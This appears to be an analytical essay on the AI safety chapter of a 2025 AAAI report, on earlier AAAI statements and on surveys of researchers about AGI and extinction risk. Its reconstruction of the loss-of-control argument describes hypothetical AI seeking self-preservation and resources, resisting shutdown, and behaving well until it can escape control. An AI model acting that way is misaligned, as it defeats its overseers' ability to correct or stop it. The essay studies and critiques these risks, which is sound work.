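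This is a plausible account of the mood in computer science departments, but it leaves out much of the history of the ideas, because computer scientists never entirely gave up the subject. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace thinking about AI's existential risks back to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a group of "thoughtful computer scientists" that the AAAI itself convened to consider such questions. For the philosophers' role, Conitzer and Russell cite a 2016 magazine article in whose title Conitzer asks where the philosophical scrutiny of AI is, which suggests that philosophers hadn't done much of this work either.

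If researchers in the field kept quiet for so long to protect their reputations, their silence is poor evidence that the risk is small. In his chapter on hype, Brooks draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same AI winters, treating the failed promises as a reason to distrust bold claims about the future. Both lessons can be right, because a history of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt any particular date for superhuman AI but not a good reason to have no plan for it.

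### The argument for loss of control

The chairs quote Turing, who said in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control." They call this the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than people. But greater ability doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to take control of anything. Chess programs have beaten every human for years and show no interest in anything except chess. The reason has to come from the more detailed argument that follows, which one can reconstruct in five steps:

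1. People build AI systems that are more capable than people across the board.
2. It is very difficult to specify objectives correctly.
3. The systems will therefore very likely pursue objectives that conflict with people's own.
4. Self-preservation and the acquisition of resources help with almost any objective, so the systems will pursue those too.
5. People will therefore be unable to stop them.

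This passage is part of the chapter's history, so it partly describes what one community believes, and the two chairs may not both accept every step. Russell clearly accepts most of it. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he told senators that his research addresses the question "how do we maintain power, forever, over entities" that will eventually be more powerful than we are.

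#### More capable than people

The chairs assume this step without arguing for it. The 76% of respondents who doubted scaling were doubting one route to AGI, and the rest of the argument would still apply if researchers got there by another. Readers who share that doubt may feel that the danger is remote, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites the AAAI report in this context, as a sign that many researchers don't expect AGI to come from the dominant approach.

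An AI system also wouldn't need to surpass people at everything to be very hard to stop. Being far better than people at breaking into computers and at persuasion could be enough, even if it were very bad at everyday tasks such as making coffee.

#### The King Midas problem

The chairs name the problem after King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, but his food turned to gold too. They give no example in that passage, though the chapter has a good one elsewhere. Researchers reversed one sign in the objective of a drug-design system that was supposed to avoid toxic molecules, and it produced highly toxic ones. They did this deliberately to demonstrate the danger, but the case shows how small an error in an objective can make a capable system do the reverse of what its designers wanted.

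The usual reply is that language models have made the problem much easier. The god who granted Midas's wish took it literally, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so it would infer that Midas still wanted to be able to eat. Developers now steer models with principles written in plain English, which earlier systems could not have used.

This reply is strong if the problem is that someone has to write down a perfect formula. It is weaker if training has given the system some other goal, because a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. The difficulty then is to check which goal the system is pursuing. The chairs are pessimistic about this, and they see "a serious question" about whether any current approach to alignment is the right one.

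#### From difficult to very likely

The difficulty of specifying objectives doesn't show that AI will "very likely" have the wrong ones, because people often manage difficult things. The number of attempts makes a large difference. If 20 laboratories each built a system with an independent 5% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). But the laboratories use similar methods and copy each other's, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent. In the extreme case, where either all the systems are flawed or none are, the chance would still be 5%.

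Every government and company pursues goals that differ somewhat from what the public wants, and people usually live with this and correct the worst of it. So the argument also requires either a large error in the system's goals or a system so powerful that even a small error does great damage before anyone can correct it.

#### Are self-preservation and resources "logical necessities"?

The chairs write that such instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it achieve something else, "are logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". This claim, the strongest in the passage, is overstated.

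There is a good argument for the weaker claim that self-preservation and resources are useful for a wide range of objectives. A system can always leave extra money, computers or time unused, so having them never worsens the best result it can achieve. A system that has been switched off usually achieves nothing. But self-preservation and resources aren't necessary for every objective, and getting them takes time and effort. A program that has one second to find the quickest route to the airport has no use for a bank account, and deleting the program afterwards doesn't affect the result. The argument applies best to systems that plan how to achieve long-term goals.

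Russell's own research contains a counterexample. In 2016 he and three colleagues described the "off-switch game", a simple model in which a machine wants only what is good for its owner but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of costing her 20. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
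- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, and she allows the action only when it would help her, the average result is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

So the machine does best by leaving her in control of the switch. It can accept being switched off because it learns something about its objective from her decision.

The result depends on the machine's uncertainty, because a machine that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. The owner also has to be reasonably competent. If she chose wrongly more than about 46% of the time, the machine would get a better average result by acting without her. Someone still has to build a machine whose goal is its owner's good, which is the difficulty the argument started with. So the off-switch game doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe, but it does show that resistance to being switched off is a likely result of some designs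 rather than a logical necessity. This is a more hopeful conclusion than the chapter's wording allows.

#### Unable to stop them

The last step has the least support, because a system that wants to stay switched on may not be able to. A grandmaster who starts without her queen can lose to a much weaker player, and an AI system might be similarly handicapped if people control its hardware, monitor it and have other AI systems to help them. But a capable system with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well until its position improved, so people might not realise they needed to act.

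The chairs don't treat the outcome as settled either. One of their research questions is "What might be early warning signs that AI systems are escaping human control?", and such signs would be of little use if nobody could respond to them.

#### How strong does the argument need to be?

The argument depends on four claims, any of which could be false: that the systems are built, that their objectives conflict with ours, that they seek power as a result, and that people can't stop them. The difficulty of specifying objectives supports the second claim, so it isn't counted separately. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of losing control would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that the conclusion can be much less certain than any single step.

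The chairs didn't need language as strong as "logical necessities". Their moral claim is only about AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. If loss of control would probably lead to extinction, then even the 6% case carries a significant chance of it, and "useful for many objectives" would have been enough to support their claim.

### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Some people who study present harms distrust the whole subject. The chairs, citing an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, write that these critics suspect companies of stressing extreme outcomes to make their products seem more important and to divert attention from harms they are already causing. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AI's boosters and people who warn of extinction both help to "prop up" a vision of AI with supreme powers. It quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding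 announcement, which described the possible benefits and the possible damage of human-level AI as equally hard to imagine.

Conitzer and Russell answer that one can "reasonably wonder" whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity. They concede that a sense of inevitability could discourage any effective response, and that immediate harms deserve attention.

This reply is weak. A company could well benefit if the story impressed investors or led to rules that only large companies could afford to follow. It could also lose a great deal, because people who believe a product may kill them tend to want it banned. Which effect is larger probably varies by company and year.

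The chairs could have given a better answer, that a company's motives are weak evidence about whether the risk is real. Turing had nothing to sell when he raised the concern in 1951. The objection also includes the factual claim that worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms. The chapter's own survey gives a little evidence against this, since respondents ranked misinformation and privacy as their top concerns after two years of headlines about extinction.

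### How much weight the chapter gives it

The three takeaways do not mention human extinction, although the chairs discussed it. They list cybercrime and autonomous weapons as threats that need immediate attention, along with "the ethical implications of novel AI techniques". Loss of control comes up in the history and in the research challenges, where one of 28 questions mentions AI escaping human control and another is about what "failsafe AI" would look like.

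Conitzer and Russell write that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms" to deal with the risks of AI, which include extinction. They don't give a probability or date for a catastrophe, and they don't call for a pause. They mention the best-known proposal for one, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, only to show that leading academics have become more willing to speak about the future.

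The report describes present harms in more detail. The chairs cite romance scams in which software changes the scammer's face during a video call, fake pornography made for revenge, and a man who used ChatGPT to help plan a bombing. Each of these harms has grown as AI systems have become more capable, which supports the chairs' view that near and distant risks are connected. The examples are also easier for a general reader to believe, which may be why the chairs chose them.

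The chapter has only two pages of argument after its history, and it is meant to unite both camps. Opening with extinction would probably have lost half of those readers. Still, the emphasis is much milder than Russell's own. He told the Senate that regulation has "a huge role to play" in keeping AI under control, whereas the chapter raises questions about oversight without answering them.

The chapter's open questions on alignment are among its most interesting, and most would remain even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system. A system could obey its owners perfectly and still handle these questions badly. How should it weigh the interests of everyone alive, or of people not yet born? How can people make sure that it doesn't change their preferences to make them easier to satisfy? What should it do if its mere existence leaves people without a sense of purpose?

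### What worried the respondents

The survey's results on ethics and safety come from about 160 people, judging by the decimals in the percentages. Misinformation was the most common concern, at 75%, followed by privacy at 58.75% and responsibility at 49.38%. People could choose more than one concern, since the figures add up to far more than 100%.

Loss of control is not among the three, but that doesn't show that AI researchers are unworried about it. The AAAI hasn't published the list of options, so loss of control may not have been on it. The chapter presents the three as "ethical challenges", and a question that used that phrase might well have omitted a danger that many people consider a safety issue. If loss of control was on the list, fewer respondents presumably chose it than chose responsibility, but 45% of respondents could still have chosen it.

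In a larger survey, researchers' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given by 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When respondents picked negative effects from a list, disinformation came first, followed by the use of data without consent and by cybercrime, much as in the AAAI's results. When they had to write down their biggest worry, only 9% wrote about misinformation. Malicious use came first, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and 3% named existential risk.

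So a concern can top a list even if few people consider it their greatest worry. The written answers also don't suggest that a large group of researchers was eager to mention extinction. But they don't show how many would have selected it as one of several concerns, which is the figure needed for a comparison with the AAAI's 75%.

In the AAAI's survey, 85.5% of respondents favoured multidisciplinary approaches to making AI safer, 74.38% favoured education and 60.62% favoured regulation. Regulation was less popular than technical research, which is unsurprising in a survey of technical researchers. Some respondents wanted legal accountability and enforceable standards. Others thought regulation was pointless because nobody upholds the existing standards. One complained that students graduate and do "exactly the opposite of what the world needs".

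Support for the chapter's thesis was moderate, with 55.63% of respondents agreeing that people working on short-term ethics and people working on long-term risks should coordinate better. The summary calls the long-term work "speculative", which is odd because the chapter's chairs argue that some of it no longer is.

More respondents, 76.25%, chose joint conferences as a way to foster collaboration. If the same 160 people answered both questions, at least 33 of them recommended joint conferences without having said that the two groups should coordinate better. The most likely explanation is that the conference question was about how to bring the groups together, which people can answer without caring much whether it happens. The 55.63% figure is therefore the better measure of how many respondents agreed with Conitzer and Russell.

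### Three answers about AGI

The chapter on AGI sums up its survey results as "a cautious yet forward-moving approach", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, and says that researchers favour responsible development over "a race toward AGI". The summary rests mainly on three answers. Journalists described them in noticeably different words:

| Result | TechSpot | The Decoder | RTInsights |
|---|---|---|---|
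| 77% | Put an acceptable risk-benefit profile first; 23% "are focused on" pursuing AGI | Not mentioned | Most put risk and benefit before a race to AGI |
| 82% | Want privately developed AGI to be "publicly owned" | Want it to be "publicly controlled" | Not mentioned |
| 70% | Oppose a halt until "full safety mechanisms" exist | Oppose a pause until "safety mechanisms" exist | Most oppose a halt or think nobody could enforce one |

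#### Acceptable risk before AGI

According to a sentence in the chapter that O'Donovan and colleagues quote, 77% of respondents put building AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The other 23% chose AGI. The two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one or the other.

The two options are compatible, since someone could pursue AGI directly while insisting on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, as every leading laboratory says it does. The word "acceptable" also makes the risk-benefit option hard to reject, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance. Given that wording, it is a little surprising that nearly a quarter of respondents chose AGI.

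The 77% may have had reasons other than catastrophic risk for their answer. Someone who builds software for reading X-rays may care about risk and benefit every day without ever thinking about AGI. Others may object to AGI as a goal because they find it vague or overhyped. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that the field pursue several specific goals, and suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" if it must have a single one. Someone who agreed with that would have chosen the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

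Van der Weij fairly and modestly takes the result as a sign that researchers have no consensus on AGI as the primary goal. TechSpot's version is slightly wrong, because what people think the field should prioritize differs from what they work on.

#### Public ownership

Public control doesn't require public ownership. In many countries, private companies own the electricity grid while a public regulator sets their prices and can fine them for failures. Someone who wanted AGI to work like that would agree with "publicly controlled" but might reject "publicly owned". In American usage, "publicly owned" can also describe a company whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, like Google's parent company. Few respondents probably read it that way, but over half were in North America.

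If TechSpot's wording is right, four-fifths of a mostly academic group wanted to take AGI away from the company that made it, which is remarkable given how valuable AGI could be. The question may have increased support by mentioning a good cause, since TechSpot adds that the purpose is "to mitigate global risks and ethical concerns". None of the published accounts explains which public would own AGI, and respondents from different countries may have had different publics in mind.

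Public ownership also does little to prevent loss of control. It could spread the benefits of AGI more widely and stop one company from gaining too much power, but an AI system that has the wrong objective and can't be stopped is just as dangerous when the public owns it.

#### Against a halt

The question about a halt set a very demanding condition. RTInsights describes the proposal as stopping AGI research until researchers had methods for "fully controlling" the systems. Nobody fully controls aircraft or medicines, and it is hard to see how researchers could learn to control AGI without studying it. Someone could oppose this proposal and still want laboratories to slow down.

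The signatories of the 2023 open letter, who included Russell and Bengio, asked for much less than the halt in the AAAI's question. They wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and specified that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general". Any of them could have opposed the AAAI's halt without contradicting the letter.

RTInsights also writes that the majority either didn't support a halt or believed one would be "unenforceable". If these were separate answers on the questionnaire and the panel added them together, some of the 70% may have liked the idea of a halt but thought it wouldn't work. The remaining 30% may include people with no opinion, so outright support for the proposal was at most 30%.

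Researchers can oppose a halt without wanting rapid development. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers were against developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, apparently drawing on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey.

The American public answered a similar question very differently. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "pause" sounds milder than the AAAI's "halt". But the two conditions were about equally strict, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap. The AAAI surveyed researchers, who know more about the technology than the public does but whose careers depend on it, so it would have been strange if most had said that research should stop.

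#### Do the answers fit together?

The three answers are compatible. A person can want researchers to put safety first and the public to own the result, and still think that stopping all research is a bad way to achieve either. Doubt about scaling makes these views even easier to hold together, because someone who thinks current methods won't lead to AGI has little reason to stop people from using them.

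The three percentages don't show how many respondents held all three majority views. If the same people answered all three questions, between 29% (77 + 82 + 70 − 200) and 70% of them gave all three majority answers. The panel's description of researchers as "cautious yet forward-moving" could therefore fit most respondents or fewer than a third of them.

The panel returned to the subject in the AAAI's video series on the report, which opened with Hoos, Horvitz and Russell discussing the development of AGI. Russell had signed the pause letter, whereas 70% of respondents to the survey he spoke about had rejected a halt.

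## How far had the AAAI moved from its earlier statements on long-term risk?

In August 2009, an AAAI panel suggested telling the public that AI was unlikely to get out of control. In April 2023, 19 current and former leaders of the society published an open letter about AI that didn't mention loss of control. Conitzer and Russell's chapter on ethics and safety in the 2025 report set out an argument that people would probably lose control of AI more capable than themselves.

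### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Horvitz set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, while he was the AAAI's president, and chaired it with Selman. The panel's commission included "a review and response" to concerns about losing human control of intelligent computers. The members were also asked to consider whether research needed guidelines.

Much of the pressure came from outside the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones, in an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the idea of the singularity, when smarter-than-human machines would change the world so fast that the human era would end. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009) reported that Horvitz felt researchers would have to make a statement "sooner or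 later". He compared these ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will suddenly rise to heaven. The comparison isn't neutral, but he made it after the panel had met, so it may have been a conclusion rather than a prejudice.

The panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, but not Russell or Conitzer. They split into three groups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress and control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After months of emails and calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

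In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had already halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. The AI panel wanted to follow their example of social responsibility and write an equally readable report. But Horvitz and Selman write that "the symbolism stops there", and that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

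### The interim report

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's group thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists focused too much on utopia and catastrophe. It suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", so that people would pay more attention to shorter-term problems.

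The panel agreed that more research into verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely each version was. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report included neither that idea nor any guidelines for research.

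The main weakness of Horvitz and Selman's interim report is that it recommends explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable but does not explain why itself. The closest it comes to a reason is the field's slow progress. The final report might have explained more, but when a 2012 book reprinted the interim report, the abstract still said that the final report had not come out.

The same book printed a reply by the computer scientist Itamar Arel. He argued that a conceptual breakthrough could come fairly soon, and that researchers should start by assuming human-level AI was possible, then ask how long people would have to influence its course. Dismissing such scenarios, he wrote, could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He also called deep learning a promising result of work on the brain. Vinge's reply was friendlier. He agreed with the panel that software that helps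 people and machines work together was important, and thought it the best way to ensure a good outcome.

The panel was more successful with nearer dangers. Horvitz and Selman warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret, though they knew of no such case yet. According to The New York Times, members also asked what a criminal could do with a speech system that passed for human. By 2025, romance scammers were using AI-generated faces in a similar way.

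It is harder to say whether the panel was wrong about loss of control, because it gave no dates or probabilities and nothing it called a radical outcome has happened. But its confidence was based on the slow progress of AI at the time, and progress has since sped up.

### Selman's account of the change

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalls that the panel generally thought AI needed careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings of risk had come from outside the field, and panel members found them alarmist. He writes that five years later the mood had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

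Selman gives several causes, the main one being that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would supply the perception. Even Stanley, the car that won a driverless race across the desert in 2005, drove "blind", in his word. Once perception worked, researchers could apply those older methods to the real world. He also mentions deep learning, data from large numbers of people, and investment on an unprecedented scale by companies such as Google and Baidu.

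Selman adds that AI researchers did not predict the success of deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and mostly needed far more computing power and data, but many researchers had moved on to other methods. This counts against the 2009 panel's confidence, because leading experts who didn't foresee an advance only a few years away were not reliable judges of what was unlikely in the long term. It is also a reason to be wary of confident predictions of disaster.

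Grosz, another member, described the panel a little differently in 2015. The slides for *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* list technical surprises such as deep learning among the panel's findings, along with "differences of opinion" in the field about loss of control. Neither point is in the interim report. Grosz may have been recalling discussions that the chairs left out, or describing 2009 with hindsight.

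Selman saw no consensus on what to do about the risk. In 1975 the experiments had endangered the researchers, and physical containment dealt with much of the danger, but AI had no such simple solution. He thought researchers could probably agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but not the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars need autonomy. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one. He credited Russell with the general idea of safety by design.

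Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, credits the 2009 panel's Asilomar discussions with inspiring Stanford's AI100 study, which gathers experts every five years. According to Grosz, the donors' founding memo listed loss of control as one of 18 topics. Under another topic, public outreach, she asks in her slides whether anxiety about losing control might delay useful applications or shut down important research. The 2009 panel had a similar concern, which is reasonable because a false alarm can also do harm.

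### The letter of April 2023

In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The AAAI leaders' letter came out the following month, according to The Peak's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ has some regrets*. Rossi signed it as president, along with president-elect Stephen Smith and 17 former presidents. The earliest of these, Ed Feigenbaum, took office in 1980. Eight of the 19 signatories later sat on the 2025 panel.

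In the letter, which the AAAI published on its website, the signatories promise "a balanced perspective". They begin with benefits, from cancer screening to weather forecasts. The risks they list are errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs. They come closest to the subject of the 2009 panel when they praise work on both the "short-term and longer-term effects" of AI.

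They made requests of several groups:

- Governments should fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications and stop criminal uses.
- Companies should give university researchers access to their models and be open about their work on safety and fairness.
- The AAAI and its members should do more on safety, ethics and AI's effects on society.

The signatories neither supported nor criticised a pause. Most of them worked at universities, which would have gained from the money and the access, though outsiders can't check a model unless they can study it.

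Disagreement among the signatories may explain the silence about loss of control. Selman had also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which called for a pause. Horvitz opposed a pause in an interview at the end of April, published as *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts* (Mathews, 2023). He respected the people who had signed and thought their concern reasonable, but he called the request "ill-defined" and preferred "an acceleration of research and development". He was least concerned about machines outsmarting people in a way people couldn't escape, and perhaps most concerned about disinformation, manipulation and impersonation. The two men who had chaired the 2009 panel now disagreed in public about whether to pause, so a letter they were both willing to sign could hardly have taken a side.

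### The three documents compared

| | Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | AAAI leaders' letter, 2023 | AAAI safety chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a serious risk? | Unlikely, but worth some research | No mention | Yes, with an argument for why |
| Who should deal with AI's risks? | Mainly AI scientists, with help from ethicists, psychologists and lawyers | Researchers, governments, companies and civil society | Researchers in many disciplines, though the division of work is an open question |
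| What should they do? | Study how to verify systems' behaviour, and reassure the public | Fund academic research, open up company models, regulate applications | Work across disciplines, oversee systems continuously, make responsibility clearer |

The biggest change is in the first row. In 2009 the panel treated loss of control mainly as a popular fear to correct, and in 2025 two senior researchers presented it as a danger supported by a serious argument. Their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, which the earlier panel had concentrated on. They assume only that AI becomes more capable than people, at whatever speed. Someone could therefore share the 2009 panel's doubts about an explosion and still accept the 2025 argument.

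Views about responsibility also changed, probably because the field had changed. The 2009 panel expected AI scientists to lead the innovation and so be well placed to guide it. By 2023 the society's leaders were asking companies for access to the most important systems. Conitzer and Russell later asked whether academics could work with those companies without "too large a conflict of interest". Academics had therefore become more concerned about loss of control while they were losing influence over those systems.

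The proposed remedies changed much less. All three documents support more research and discuss nearer harms, such as crime and threats to privacy, at length. None of them recommends that anyone stop building more capable systems. The chapter is more urgent in tone than the interim report, but it mostly proposes research questions.

None of the documents represents the views of the AAAI's membership as a whole. The panel's two chairs wrote the 2009 summary, which describes its members as sceptical "overall" without saying how many disagreed. The AAAI leaders state that their letter gives its signatories' views, and they address the society rather than writing on its behalf. Two chairs wrote the safety chapter, and Brooks's chapter on hype, in the same report, is much closer in outlook to the 2009 panel.

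The 2009 and 2025 reports may therefore differ partly because of who wrote them. Seven people sat on both panels, but none of them chaired the safety chapter. Conitzer and Russell cite the Future of Life Institute's letter in that chapter without mentioning that they had both signed it. If Rossi had given the chapter to Horvitz, it might have read more like the interim report.

Selman's record is better evidence that at least some researchers changed their minds, because he co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009 and signed the call for a pause in 2023. Horvitz seems to have moved less. His 2024 essay lists recognised risks including biosecurity, fairness and the integrity of information, but not loss of control. The same month, though, he, Conitzer and two other researchers published *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a set of research priorities that calls for work to "enable robust human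 guidance and oversight" of AI systems. People can support such work whether they fear a takeover or only ordinary mistakes.

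## How do the findings compare with other surveys of AI researchers?

Other surveys of AI researchers mostly agree with the AAAI's on the topics they share. These include doubt about scaling, though only one small survey has a closely comparable question. The other surveys also cover when AGI might arrive and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which the AAAI's published results do not.

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people which ideas about AI risk they knew and which they believed. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey, and their paper also summarises a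 survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues.

| Survey | Date | Whom the organisers invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues, including the AAAI's conference | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | Probably 2024 | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one conference | 111 | 10% |
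| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | Authors of journal articles | 2,352 | 8% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts has the strongest method of the four. According to its *FAQ*, it wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents $50 and checked how they differed from people who hadn't replied.

All of these surveys are now old. Tech Brew points out that even O'Donovan and colleagues collected responses before reasoning models arrived. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results.

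### Doubt about scaling

In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that "existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". In the AAAI's survey, 76% thought scaling was unlikely to work, so at most 24% thought it likely. The two results are close, but partly by luck. Field's statement is easier to accept because "can" requires only that success is possible, but harder to accept because he defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

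His results also bear on the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that optimists about current methods leave academia for companies. People in industry were slightly more sceptical than academics, averaging 2.29 against 2.40 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers were the most confident in current methods, at 3.57. But these averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers, and people in industry don't necessarily work at leading laboratories, so the suggestion could easily still be right.

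When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. They set no date and did not define AGI, so someone who expected it in 2150 by an undiscovered method could have agreed. If the AAAI's respondents were similar, many of the 76% who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI still expected it to come eventually by another route.

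### Dates for AGI

Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

The exact dates are not very reliable, because the answers changed with how the question was asked. Other respondents answered a nearly identical question about when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, and their 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap that large is very hard to justify. The format of the question also affected the forecasts. People who were given a probability and asked for a year forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of people who were given a year and asked for a probability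 implied 34 years.

The 13-year shift between rounds is better evidence because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved earlier, from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues.

In all three published rounds, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Over half of the AAAI's respondents came from North America and a fifth from Asia, so a sample with more Asian researchers might have been less sceptical about scaling.

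The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the panel's median member expected AI to matter as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". The members disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

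The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. Whether this counts as AI solving it depends on how much human guidance the question allowed. If it does count, the result was 2.7 times as likely on the higher forecast as on the lower one (81 divided by 30). This favours the optimists on the panel, but one event can't show that they are better forecasters in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so there is no good way to check how well experts predict it.

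### The chance of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median estimate for this outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

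Dietterich, a former AAAI president who also sat on the 2025 panel, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objects to telling respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, since not every researcher accepts this. He says almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He doubts that most respondents analyze each risk carefully before they answer, so he would rather fund research that does.

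The complaint about the assumption matters less than one might expect. Each respondent also got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions didn't ask anyone to assume that such machines would exist, and the median answers were still 5% or 10%.

Dietterich's point about the wording is better supported. One of the three questions asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have doubled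 the median answer.

The FAQ discusses a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more accurate. That is fair, but it is equally hard to show that 5% is accurate.

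Most of the FAQ answers a different criticism, that worried people were more likely to take part. Here the defence is strong:

- The invitation called the subject "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

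Some sceptics, including Dietterich, did not take part, but their absence can't explain the result. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts suggests they could be about 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. Even if it is, and all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share who put it at 5% or more would fall only from 58% to about 53%, assuming the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents.

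None of this rebuts the complaint about wording. The wording of a question probably has the most influence on people who can't remember thinking about its subject, so their median of 5% is weak evidence that the questions were neutral.

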